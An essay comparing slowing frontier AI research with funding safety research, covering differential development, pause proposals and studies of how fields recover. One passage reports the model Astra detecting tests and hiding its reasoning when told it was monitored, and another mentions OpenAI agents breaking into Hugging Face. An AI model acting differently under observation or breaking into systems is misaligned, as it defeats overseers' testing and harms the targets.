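# Slowing AI capability research or investing in safety research: which reduces AI risk more

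## The argument for safety research over slowing capability research

AI risk is the chance of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, above all a lasting loss of human control over AI. People who take this risk seriously disagree about how to reduce it. Some want to slow capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, for instance through larger training runs or better algorithms. Others would leave capability research alone and spend more on safety research, which makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Much of safety research is alignment research, in which researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The rest includes testing systems for dangerous abilities and finding ways to contain a system that has the wrong goals.

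The dispute is about the most capable AI systems and the few developers who build them, together called the frontier. Hardly anyone wants to slow work on simpler systems such as spam filters.

### Differential technological development

Both camps draw on differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *Existential Risks* in 2002. Bostrom argued that if a technology has large commercial potential and can be made without rare materials or large plants, some independent power will probably develop it even if others ban it. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on a weapon that copies itself in the wild could end humanity. Bostrom thought people could still affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so he proposed delaying the dangerous ones and accelerating the beneficial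 ones, especially those that protect against the others. In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

That definition has two halves, delay and acceleration, and the argument over AI is largely about whether to drop the first.

In 2002, Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to promote rather than delay. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other threats, particularly nanotechnology. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is mainly about the dangers of AI, he applied the principle of delaying some technologies and promoting others to the governance of AI itself.

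The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would still class work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders how much such classifications depend on whichever danger people are discussing at the time. Other technologies are also hard to classify. A missile shield looks defensive, yet many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield would make an American first strike more likely. Anyone who argues for funding protective work therefore needs to explain which work is protective. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

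### What counts as a slowdown

A slowdown is any measure that makes the most capable AI arrive later than it otherwise would. The mildest kind is pacing, where development continues at a limited rate. A pause stops a defined kind of development for a time, such as the largest training runs. A ban lasts indefinitely or until developers can meet some standard of safety.

Discouragement targets people rather than projects. Its advocates ask students not to enter the field and engineers not to take jobs in it. One job-seeker, commenting on *Request*, a forum post asking readers to stop advancing AI capabilities, promised to try to avoid such work but did not know how far the duty extended. The same person was struggling to find a job in AI safety, especially outside the United States.

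*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) describes three kinds of slowdown. Progress as a whole may slow, as when funding falls. People and money may move from riskier projects to others. Or researchers may halt some category of work until they can be confident that it is safe. The second kind can also be an investment in safety research, as when a company transfers fifty engineers from capability research to safety research.

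Most of the ways to slow AI on Grace's list are mundane. People can decline to work on frontier AI or to fund it. Laboratories can agree in advance on what they will do in specified situations, or publish less of what would help their rivals. Governments can regulate the production and sale of computing hardware. Grace suspected that the phrase "slow down AI" makes people think of sabotage or terrorism, and that they then drop the subject before considering these options.

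This section is about lawful policy and voluntary choice, not violence. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, police arrested a twenty-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. PauseAI condemned the attack without qualification, along with "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in this debate who talk about destroying research capacity mean budgets, careers and access to equipment.

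### The argument and its premises

A commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum that discusses AI risk, argued for building up safety research instead of slowing AI. The comment appeared under "Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage", a post of 23 September 2022 in which a user called Yitz criticized AI companies for presenting content filters as "AI safety". According to the commenter, the "common view" on the forum was to wreck society's capabilities to delay AI, in the hope that somebody would do the safety work decades or centuries later. The commenter thought it would make far more sense to raise funding, create research positions and attract technical people from other branches of engineering. The commenter guessed that people didn't see this because they had despaired of making others understand the danger and, since destruction is so much easier than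 creation, were "naturally seduced to destroy research capacity".

The whole comment is a few sentences long and leaves some steps unspoken. In its strongest form the argument is this:

1. Slowing capability research works by destroying research capacity, that is, the people, knowledge, equipment and money that let a field make progress.
2. Slowing appeals to people because destruction is easier than creation and because they despair of persuading others. Neither is evidence that it reduces the risk.
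3. Delay produces no safety by itself. Somebody still has to do the safety work.
4. More money, more research posts and engineers from other fields can speed up safety research enough to have it ready in time.
5. Therefore investment in safety research reduces AI risk more than slowing capability research does.

Premise 1 fits some measures much better than others. A campaign that keeps students away may leave a field short of trained people for a generation, but a cap on the size of training runs leaves the researchers and their machines in place and forbids only one use of them. The commenter had delays of decades or centuries in mind, which would probably require dismantling a field, and so was assessing the most drastic version of the policy. Grace allowed that huge efforts might delay progress by only a couple of years, though she was not sure that this was the limit, and asked whether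 even that could be worth it.

The conclusion doesn't need premise 2, which is about why people favour slowing. If a pause would prevent a catastrophe, it would do so whatever its supporters' motives were. Their motives matter only because agreement among many well-informed people is some evidence for a policy, and it is weaker evidence if they reached their view out of frustration. This is relevant only if many well-informed people did favour slowing.

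Most advocates of slowing would accept premise 3 as it stands. Grace valued delay for what could happen during it. She argued that safety and policy work goes on every year, that relations between states shift, and that public opinion can turn quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the Covid pandemic. The commenter imagined delay as waiting for researchers to finish, but Grace also had political changes in mind.

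The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, and in particular on the word "enough". For safety research to reduce risk, more money and people must produce the right research before dangerous systems arrive, which is harder to believe than that they would produce more research. The job-seeker who could not find a safety post is a small piece of evidence that willing people existed and positions did not, a shortage that money can fix. But this is only one person, and a field with plenty of funded posts can still be stuck on its central problem.

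Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion settles what to do only if people have to choose between slowing capability research and investing in safety. In a spreadsheet model Grace built, a developer does both by moving its effort from capability to safety. Two developers race to build the first AI system of human-level generality, and each divides its effort between capability and safety. In one version, a misaligned system has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre outcome for a while. One developer puts all its effort into capability. Half of the other's safety work carries over to this rival, but putting all its effort into safety lowers its own chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero. That is still its best choice in the model, because making the rival's system halfway safe is worth more than winning with an unsafe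 one. Grace thought most people's intuition would be to race instead. She called her models flawed in many ways, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that half the safety work carries over, but she needed the models only to show that the intuition is unreliable.

### Was slowing the common view?

The evidence from the period mostly contradicts the commenter. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote, in a passage Nielsen quotes, that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed to him infeasible and misdirected. He wanted researchers to change the field's goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. The commenter made a similar recommendation eight years later.

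Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022, three months after Yitz's post. She had the impression that people worried about extinction from AI had historically dismissed or ignored the option of actively slowing it down, though they did endorse not speeding it up. She agreed with another writer that the subject had been close to taboo. Much of her essay answers arguments people had given her against slowing AI, including a set that the blogger Scott Alexander had collected earlier that year.

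She wrote that AI safety is a large community and that she saw it from only one person's position. She also granted that people gave serious attention to some forms of slowing under other names, and she noticed that others had recently come to think the neglect was a mistake. The commenter may therefore have read several threads in which that shift was under way and taken them for the settled opinion of the forum. "The common view" was wrong as a description of where people worried about AI had been putting their effort.

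Grace's conversations also count against the commenter's psychological explanation, that despair of persuading others pushed people towards slowing. People told her that slowing was hopeless because it would require convincing AI professors, governments or the public, and they went back to technical work. If persuasion is hopeless, premise 4 is also doubtful, because funders and engineers from other fields won't move into safety research unless somebody convinces them that it matters.

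Grace doubted that it was hopeless. She pointed to a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and to conversations with strangers, including a driver in Santiago who was already worried. The conversations are thin evidence, as she more or less admitted, but later events have somewhat strengthened her case. Transformer reported that by the spring of 2026 an NBC News poll had found that American voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. However, those voters worry mostly about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, and it is unclear how many would support a slowdown to prevent a loss of control.

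Grace's firmest complaint was that people who met enormous obstacles in technical alignment with enormous effort treated obstacles in policy as a reason to stop thinking. In her mock dialogue, some people spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good super-AI and find it too hard. When somebody then suggests trying to stop the dangerous kind from being built, they reply that this would mean coordinating lots of people, and that they are not delusional. Grace thought it far from obvious that coordination is harder than building a safe version of a world-dominating machine before anybody else builds an unsafe one.

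This is a good objection to dismissing slowdowns, but it also applies to advocates of slowing, who can't fairly assume that effort will overcome the obstacles to a slowdown but not the obstacles to alignment. Grace tentatively guessed that slowing AI in the near term was a good idea, though she could go either way. Her main point was that people should think about it.

Grace and the commenter agreed that destruction is easier than creation. The commenter saw this as a temptation, while Grace saw it as a reason to expect slowing to work. There are many more ways for a thing to run badly than to run well, so even clumsy regulation will tend to slow the area it touches. She gave a long list of valuable technologies that societies had held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning and geoengineering. Another was vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium. By her account,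 the US drug regulator banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is a fair example of a slowdown that held, and also of the kind of harm that opponents of slowing have in mind.

### The same position in 2026

That cost is central to an article published in the Czech daily Hospodářské noviny in September 2026, amid growing calls to restrain AI. Its author rejects both a slowdown and a race without rules, and argues that the only defensible path is to invest so much in safety that AI can advance as fast as possible. The author argues that a slowdown would have enormous costs, and that much of the burden would fall on the poorest. The article's example is a 2024 World Bank trial in Edo State, Nigeria, where secondary-school pupils worked with an AI tutor and their teachers in an afternoon programme. The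 author reports that in six weeks they advanced as far as other pupils do in a year and a half to two years.

The LessWrong commenter argued in 2022 only that safety research would reduce risk more than delay would. The Czech author also counts the benefits of AI, so in that argument slowing could be the worse policy even if it reduced risk somewhat more. A government has to consider those benefits, though a reader who cares only about preventing catastrophe can ignore them.

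The Nigerian example supports the author's argument less than it seems to, because the tutor ran on 2024 AI, which a pause in frontier training runs would not take away. Pupils in Edo would lose whatever later systems could add, but the article describes even the basic packages now available as incomparably better than what the trial used. Much of the benefit to poor countries may depend on spreading existing systems, which a pause at the frontier would not prevent, though a general collapse of AI funding could hinder it.

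The question became practical in 2026, when people who build frontier systems took it up. In a statement reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, staff of the major Western laboratories, including chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, the value of a year of delay and the value of a year's budget for safety research may both soon be very different from what they were in 2022.

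## Whether destroying research capacity is easier than creating it

Grace and the LessWrong commenter drew opposite lessons from the idea that destruction is easier than creation, and neither said in what way it is easier. Much of a research field's value lies in trained people and in results that anyone can copy, so destroying it differs from the physical destruction most people picture, such as a laboratory that took two years to build burning down in a night. Hardly any of the proposals for slowing AI involve breaking things. "Easier" could mean cheaper, quicker to pass into law, or simpler to persuade people to accept, and a slowdown may be easy in one of these ways and hard in another.

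### Cost, votes and persuasion

A single object, such as a data centre, is nearly always easier to destroy than to build. This is much less true of knowledge, and published research is harder to destroy than to create. One team can discover a better way to train AI systems, but once the team publishes the method, thousands of people have copies, and anyone who wanted to destroy it would have to reach all of them.

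A lawful slowdown also takes work to set up. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of a debate about pausing AI, describes what the participants more or less agreed a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban the largest models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps under an agency like the American drug regulator. States would track high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join the pause. Someone has to design these controls, and unlike arson, which is a one-time expense, they cost the slowdown's supporters money every year it lasts.

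Destroying research capacity is easy mainly when it doesn't matter what else is destroyed. Grace was right that clumsy regulation tends to slow whatever it touches, but a rule that holds back a handful of enormous training runs and spares hospital software, university courses and safety experiments takes careful drafting, and it will need redrafting as the technology changes. For example, a threshold set at GPT-4's level would now catch models in everyday use.

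Blocking a law is usually easier than passing one. *Veto Players* (2002), the standard account by the political scientist George Tsebelis, defines a veto player as a person or body that has to agree before policy can change. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they will all accept. A US federal bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and normally the president, and any one of them can usually stop it.

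At present this mostly helps AI developers, though the commenter might expect it to help people who want to hold AI back. Developers can start a larger training run without a new law, but a compulsory slowdown requires one. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* is a podcast discussion from the week when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down and President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy. One of its themes is that nothing survives without legislation. Such legislation would normally require Trump's signature. A foundation can pay for safety research without anyone else's approval, so in this sense creating research capacity is easier than destroying it.

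Blocking research is easier than building the capacity for it wherever people already need permission. The American drug regulator could hold up strep A vaccines for decades because developers needed its approval to test them on people. Local authorities can often refuse planning permission for data centres. Jasmine Sun recalled on ChinaTalk that data centres alarmed people more than AI accidents did in August 2026. A licensing system for large training runs would make frontier developers seek permission too, but somebody would have to enact it first.

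Governments can sometimes act without a new law. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to ban Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who presents the AI risk programme Doom Debates, welcomed the ban because it proved that officials could stop an AI system, although he thought they had handled it like a "clown show" and acted from bad motives. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, worried that such unstructured action looked selective and almost vengeful. The episode is an exception to the account of veto players, but a small one, because the government stopped one company's product rather than frontier AI development, and an administration that can impose a ban on its own authority can usually lift it the same way.

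Alarm may also spread more easily than enthusiasm. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. It would be unrealistic to try to retrain that many people as safety researchers. But agreeing that AI is moving too fast requires nothing of a voter, so the poll is weak evidence of how many would accept higher prices or a weaker national position in exchange for a slowdown. ChinaTalk's panel thought that years of talk about extinction had achieved less than a single attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An event like that can increase funding for safety research as well as support for a slowdown, so alarm does not clearly make destroying research capacity easier in general than creating it.

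### What people can undo, and whom they harm

People object to destruction partly because it is often permanent, as when an archive burns. A pause in research is easier to reverse, because governments can end it if they regret it, provided that the field still exists to resume. Releasing an AI system can be much harder to reverse. If a developer publishes a model's internal parameters and thousands of people download them, the developer can't take them back. Someone who is unsure whether a system is dangerous therefore has a reason to wait, since waiting keeps both options open. The strength of that reason depends on whether the field would survive the wait, and so partly on how well research recovers from damage.

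Destroying research capacity is also harder to justify morally than declining to create it, though that doesn't make it harder to do. Most people think it is worse to take something away than to fail to provide it. Someone who burns down a clinic has done a wrong that someone who never builds one has not. By this standard, closing AI companies and ending careers needs a strong justification, because it takes property and work from people who have them. By contrast, a cap on the next generation of training runs mostly withholds things that don't exist yet, such as medicines that a later system might have helped design.

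The moral difference between destroying something and preventing its creation shouldn't carry too much weight. A patient who needs a medicine dies without it whether somebody destroyed it or prevented its invention. And if AI developers' systems might cause a catastrophe, they are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, so stopping them looks more like preventing harm than doing it. The moral difference is a fairly good argument against dismantling a field but a weak one against a temporary cap.

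### Why cheapness doesn't favour safety research

Even if slowing AI were easier in all of these senses, it wouldn't follow that safety research reduces risk more, because ease normally counts in an option's favor.

To use invented figures, suppose a campaign for a slowdown costs $10 million and lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, after accounting for the chance that the campaign fails, while $100 million of safety research lowers it by half a point. The research does five times as much good in total, but the campaign does twice as much per dollar, so a donor with $10 million should choose the campaign. To reverse that conclusion, the commenter would have to show either that slowing reduces risk by less than half of what its supporters claim, or that it has side costs which the campaign's budget leaves out. In this example, $10 million of side costs would make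 the two options equal per dollar.

The true side costs of a slowdown would surely be far greater than that, since they include the income and useful products people would go without. So the commenter may well have a case, but it would rest on those losses or on a poor return in safety, not on how easy it is to destroy research capacity.

A tempting policy can still be a good one. A more charitable reading of the commenter's point is that people who choose whatever is easiest will put so much effort into it that another dollar or hour achieves very little. That would be a sensible reason to move some effort into safety research if people worried about AI had been focusing on slowing it, but in 2022 they were mostly focusing on safety research already.

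An action that one person can take alone is easier but also more dangerous, because nobody else gets the chance to point out a mistake. A single official can stop an AI model because of a bad argument, while a law has to overcome opposition. This is a reason to prefer slowdowns that need wide agreement, even though they are harder to achieve.

### One holdout and one discoverer

How easy a slowdown is also depends on how many people have to take part. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described shared goods whose supply depends on the smallest or largest contribution rather than the total. He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall along his own land. He called the wall a weakest-link good because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, which determines everyone's protection. A city's missile defence is a best-shot good because a single hit destroys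 the incoming missile, so the outcome depends on the best battery. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the distinction to global problems. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country where the virus still circulated, but one capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

If some AI developers stop and others continue, the delay lasts only until the fastest remaining developer builds a dangerous system. Suppose three developers would build one in 24, 27 and 36 months. If only the fastest stops, the world gains three months. If the two fastest stop, it gains twelve. The delay can last as long as the developers choose only if all three stop. This example slightly understates the effect of a partial slowdown, because rivals copy the leader and would probably slow down somewhat if the leader stopped publishing and releasing new systems.

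Company leaders describe the problem similarly. In a January 2026 interview quoted in Shapira's *Special Report*, the journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. Hassabis said "I think so", and added that the coordination would be hard. Shapira complains that Sébastien Krier, a policy lead at the same company, later replied with a mocking picture to someone who supported a coordinated slowdown, which left people unsure whether Hassabis had spoken for the company. A conditional promise like this commits a company to little until the condition is met, and rivals will trust it even less if the company seems divided.

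If one team finds a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, everyone else can read the paper and use the method without having to rediscover it. This is the greatest advantage of investing in safety research. One success among eleven projects may be worth as much as eleven successes, whereas a slowdown may achieve very little if ten developers stop and an eleventh continues.

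However, a discovery protects people only from the developers who use it. Suppose there are five frontier developers, any one of which could cause a catastrophe alone, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of adopting the new method. The chance that all five adopt it is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. So although finding the method is a best-shot problem, getting every developer to use it is again a weakest-link problem. Grace's spreadsheet model reduces this step to a single assumption, that half of one developer's safety work carries over to its rival.

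The advantage of needing only one discoverer is largest for safety methods that put little burden on the companies using them, and it shrinks towards nothing as the burden grows. Companies will adopt a method that also makes systems more reliable, because it pleases their customers. But if a method adds six months to every release, each company will be tempted to skip it, for the same reasons that rivals find it difficult to agree on a slowdown. Anyone who argues for safety research because a slowdown needs universal cooperation therefore has to explain why companies would adopt the safety methods without it.

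### Stopping a training run and emptying a field

Most of the slowdowns under discussion, like the cap on training runs, would stop an activity but leave research capacity in place. Rodriguez argues that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and the public could still use ChatGPT as it does today. Researchers could also keep studying the existing systems, which is important because safety research needs something to experiment on.

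According to Rodriguez, OpenAI found in the summer of 2026 that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. The pause destroyed no research capacity and temporarily shifted some of it to safety. But the testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Because a pause like this leaves capacity intact, a company can easily end it before resolving the concern that prompted it.

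The longer research is halted, the more the capacity for it is also lost. Chips go out of date within years, investors want a return, and engineers with nothing to train will find other work. A field would be more or less unchanged after a six-month halt, but after thirty years all that would remain is a literature, some obsolete machines and a few people close to retirement. The commenter was right about the delays they imagined, which lasted decades or centuries.

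Some people do want to target research capacity directly. Asked whether any policy could gain a lot more time, one forum writer proposed three measures for the United States, Europe and East Asia. Governments would close all AI laboratories and return their assets to shareholders. They would require AI researchers and teachers to leave their jobs and compensate them for temporarily lost earnings. They would also ban communicating technical knowledge about machine learning, whether in published papers, classrooms or private conversation, and even passing on existing books would be a crime. The writer thought this would probably gain many decades but gave no calculation.

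The writer admitted that nobody could enforce all of it, and relied on changing what researchers expect. Tens of thousands now expect praise and money for making AI more powerful. If they came to expect criticism and punishment, the writer argued, most would stop, and hardly any young people would spend years training for a shunned career. Someone who replied thought the particular policies were poor but liked the method of first asking what would gain a lot of time and only then looking for gentler ways to do it.

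This proposal fits the commenter's description of wrecking society's capabilities almost exactly, and it would also obstruct safety research, which uses the same mathematics and software as capability research. A ban on talking about machine learning would forbid alignment researchers to publish their results or train their successors, so hardly anyone could lawfully do the safety work that the decades of delay were meant to allow. The plan makes sense only for someone who expects the delay to bring something other than technical progress, or who wants delay for its own sake.

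Public shaming is a milder form of the same idea. In *holly elmore exposes ai doom enablers*, Shapira interviewed Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, who had called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic. She said nobody gets to be "serious about safety and work at Anthropic". Shame works best on people who care what the critic thinks, so Elmore's criticism probably hurts someone like Carlsmith, who has friends in the safety community, more than an engineer who has never heard of PauseAI. If so, shaming could drive safety-minded staff out of the laboratories and leave the capability teams mostly unchanged. Elmore would presumably answer that such staff give the companies respectability they don't deserve, and that losing it would slow the companies down. Both the loss of safety-minded staff and any slowdown from lost respectability would be hard to measure.

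Most people in this debate don't seem to want to destroy research capacity permanently. The *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* found the strongest support for pausing now if everyone else does too, only moderate support for shutting AI down for decades, and strong opposition to never building AI of human-level generality. Only about thirty people voted, and they chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence about advocates of slowing in general. But it does show that some people distinguish between pausing AI and never building it.

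### What happened to fields that lost people, equipment or money

Historical shocks give some idea of how easily research capacity is destroyed and how well it recovers. The best-known case is German science under the Nazis. The regime dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933 onwards, and Allied bombs hit university buildings during the Second World War. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used these events to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how promising a department's research was, so if output later fell, they were probably the cause.

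Losing 10 per cent of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely output varies). Losing 10 per cent of the physical facilities reduced it by 0.05, a quarter as much. Bombing is an easy way to destroy research capacity, but science recovered from it. The regime did lasting harm only by dismissing scientists whom the universities couldn't replace.

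However, Waldinger measured the loss to German departments, not to science as a whole. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. If one country made AI research a shunned career today, some of its researchers would move, and the most advanced work might move with them. The comparison between people and equipment may also not apply to AI, because frontier AI depends on enormous numbers of specialized chips, while much of the science of the 1930s needed only modest apparatus.

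Scientists who lose specialized equipment to fires, floods or explosions at their institutions suffer a substantial and persistent fall in output, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021). AI chips are also specialized, but they are mass-produced, so a company that lost some could normally order more unless a strict export ban prevented it. Chip controls might therefore do longer-lasting damage than the wartime evidence suggests, because wartime recovery depended on replacing what was lost.

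In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and stayed down. The decline depended more on how close their ideas were to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked nearby or been friends, apparently because they had lost access to the scientist's thinking. This is a modest decline for the loss of a star, and the estimate covers only people who had worked with one.

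In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research affected the rest of their field. They matched the wording and subject keywords of articles to identify the narrow subfields in which each scientist had recently published, then compared these 3,076 subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the deceased published 8.6 per cent more, and within five years their extra papers fully offset the collaborators' decline.

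The newcomers were mostly outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. There was little evidence that the stars had deliberately kept outsiders out. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on federal grant panels in the five years before their deaths, and only three had edited journals. It seems that outsiders had not wanted to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's collaborators held influential positions or the field was especially close-knit, although many of these differences were too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

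This is discouraging for anybody who hopes to slow AI by persuading prominent researchers to quit, because others would take their places, quite possibly with better ideas. The forum proposal tries to avoid this by deterring newcomers as well, but it would have to deter nearly all of them. Azoulay and colleagues found no gain for science as a whole, because the newcomers moved work out of other subfields without increasing their total output. Drawing scientists into safety research may also take work away from other fields, a loss that is easy to overlook.

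Frontier AI differs from these fields in two ways that the paper acknowledges as limits on its findings. Where research needs expensive, specialized equipment, the rules for access probably favour insiders, and it is an open question whether industrial research behaves like academic research. Clinical trials, the closest the data came to capital-intensive research, showed effects of similar size, but the sample was too small for a firm answer. An outsider can start a biology project with a grant and lab space, but a frontier AI project needs so much expensive computing that the most likely replacement for a departing star is someone already at a rich company.

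A government that wants to slow research usually restricts funding rather than removing researchers. The clearest case is research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can develop into any tissue in the body. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to work on cell lines that already existed. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 founding papers of the field. They separated American papers from foreign ones and used research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, as a comparison. Both fields had breakthroughs in the United States in 1998, and scientists judged them about equally important, but RNA interference faced no such restriction. If American stem-cell research fell behind foreign research and American work on RNA interference did not, the policy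 was the likely cause.

American research quickly fell behind. In 2002 and 2003, American output was 59 per cent lower relative to foreign output than the comparison predicted. The gap averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was too small to detect statistically. Over the whole period, American research was about 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The method can't detect scientists who left to found new lines of work. It also measures American output only relative to other countries, so it doesn't show how much research the world lost.

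A modest condition on grants more than halved a country's relative output within two years, which strongly supports the commenter's point about how easy destruction is. But output then rebounded while the policy was still in force. Scientists at leading universities recovered almost completely, apparently by finding other money, and Americans who worked with foreign partners suffered less than those who didn't. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* even argued that the restriction had increased funding worldwide by spurring American states, companies and philanthropists to act. That may be true of the later years, but Furman and colleagues note that little state money had arrived by the time the rebound began.

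The comparison with AI fails because a cut in public grants would barely affect frontier companies. The stem-cell researchers who recovered fastest from the loss of federal money were those with other resources, and frontier AI companies have more private money than any university. The cut would instead hurt academic groups, which do much of the independent safety research. Slowing frontier research would require a measure that binds the companies themselves, such as a limit on large training runs, which stem-cell researchers never faced an equivalent of under the Bush policy.

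The resilience in these studies supports both sides of the dispute. In a field that recovers quickly, a mistaken pause does less lasting harm than its opponents fear. But a slowdown also gains little time once the pressure to slow down eases or researchers find a way around it.

### Whether a stopped field would start again

Advocates of a pause generally expect development to resume. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, the supporter proposes that America and China agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger a pause and "green lines" that would end it. The green lines would be methods of control that both sides would need to see before continuing. AI development would probably restart under such a plan. The published methods would still exist, a more capable system would be worth a great deal to whoever built it, and stem-cell researchers regained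 most of their lost ground without waiting for permission.

Opponents worry that a pause might never end. Some argue that enforcing a worldwide pause would take institutions so powerful that they could become a permanent global tyranny, which would itself be a catastrophe. Defenders reply that states have controlled nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades without any such result. The supporter in the dialogue adds that monitoring data centres would be less intrusive than the nuclear monitoring that has worked in the past. That is plausible while dangerous training runs need huge, conspicuous data centres. If better algorithms made such runs possible with far fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch many more places, and the opponents' worry would grow stronger with every year of the pause.

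Tsebelis's account of veto players suggests how a pause could become permanent without a tyrant. People who want a pause must win over every veto player to enact it, but once it is law, the people who want to end it must do the same. Some advocates would lift a pause only on a global consensus, which could let any participating government prolong it, including one that is behind in AI and likes things as they are.

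The optimists and the pessimists probably have different kinds of pause in mind. A voluntary or loosely enforced pause would soon give way to commercial pressure, as OpenAI's did within weeks. An agreement strong enough to withstand that pressure for decades might also be hard to end when there was good reason to. Its drafters could reduce that risk by setting an expiry date and requiring every government to agree to any renewal, but then a single government could end the pause too early.

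## What a delay buys

Most advocates of slowing accept premise 3, that delay produces no safety by itself, because they value delay for what people can do in the meantime. The two sides disagree about whether more money and researchers could get the same work done without the extra time.

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, a 2024 forum post, explains that a delay without safety progress would have to last forever. Unless people learn to align or control superintelligence before they build it, they can survive only by luck or by never building it. A permanent halt would be hard to maintain because the technology keeps getting cheaper. Discarded electronics in a thrift shop outperform the largest supercomputers of the fairly recent past, and poor countries can now build things that only the richest could build a century ago.

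### Work that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its work on alignment, has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that two of them don't get through the central problems in half the time it takes one. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* quotes him conceding that new people shorten the work on average, but "not necessarily very much, and not linearly".

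Soares explains why with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*. He supposes that aligning an AI system of human-level generality takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year projects and do them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people work on them, because every step depends on the one before. If such AI is 26 years away, someone who gets all 900 years of divisible research done but brings AI forward by two years has made things worse, because the 25-year projects can no longer finish in time. If AI were 24 years away to begin with, no amount of money would let those projects finish in time, but a one-year delay would.

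His examples of such serial work, according to the post *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, are Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Einstein needed about eight years to develop general relativity, and eight Einsteins could not have done it in one year. They might have done it in five or six, because they would have tried more approaches and one might have found a shorter route. Extra researchers therefore help a little even with serial work.

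Nobody knows whether alignment includes a 25-year project whose steps must be done in sequence. Much of present safety research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, divides easily among many teams. Sequential work is a reason for delay only if the delay is long enough to finish it. If the longest project needs 25 years and dangerous AI is five years away, neither a two-year pause nor a bigger budget will get the project finished in time.

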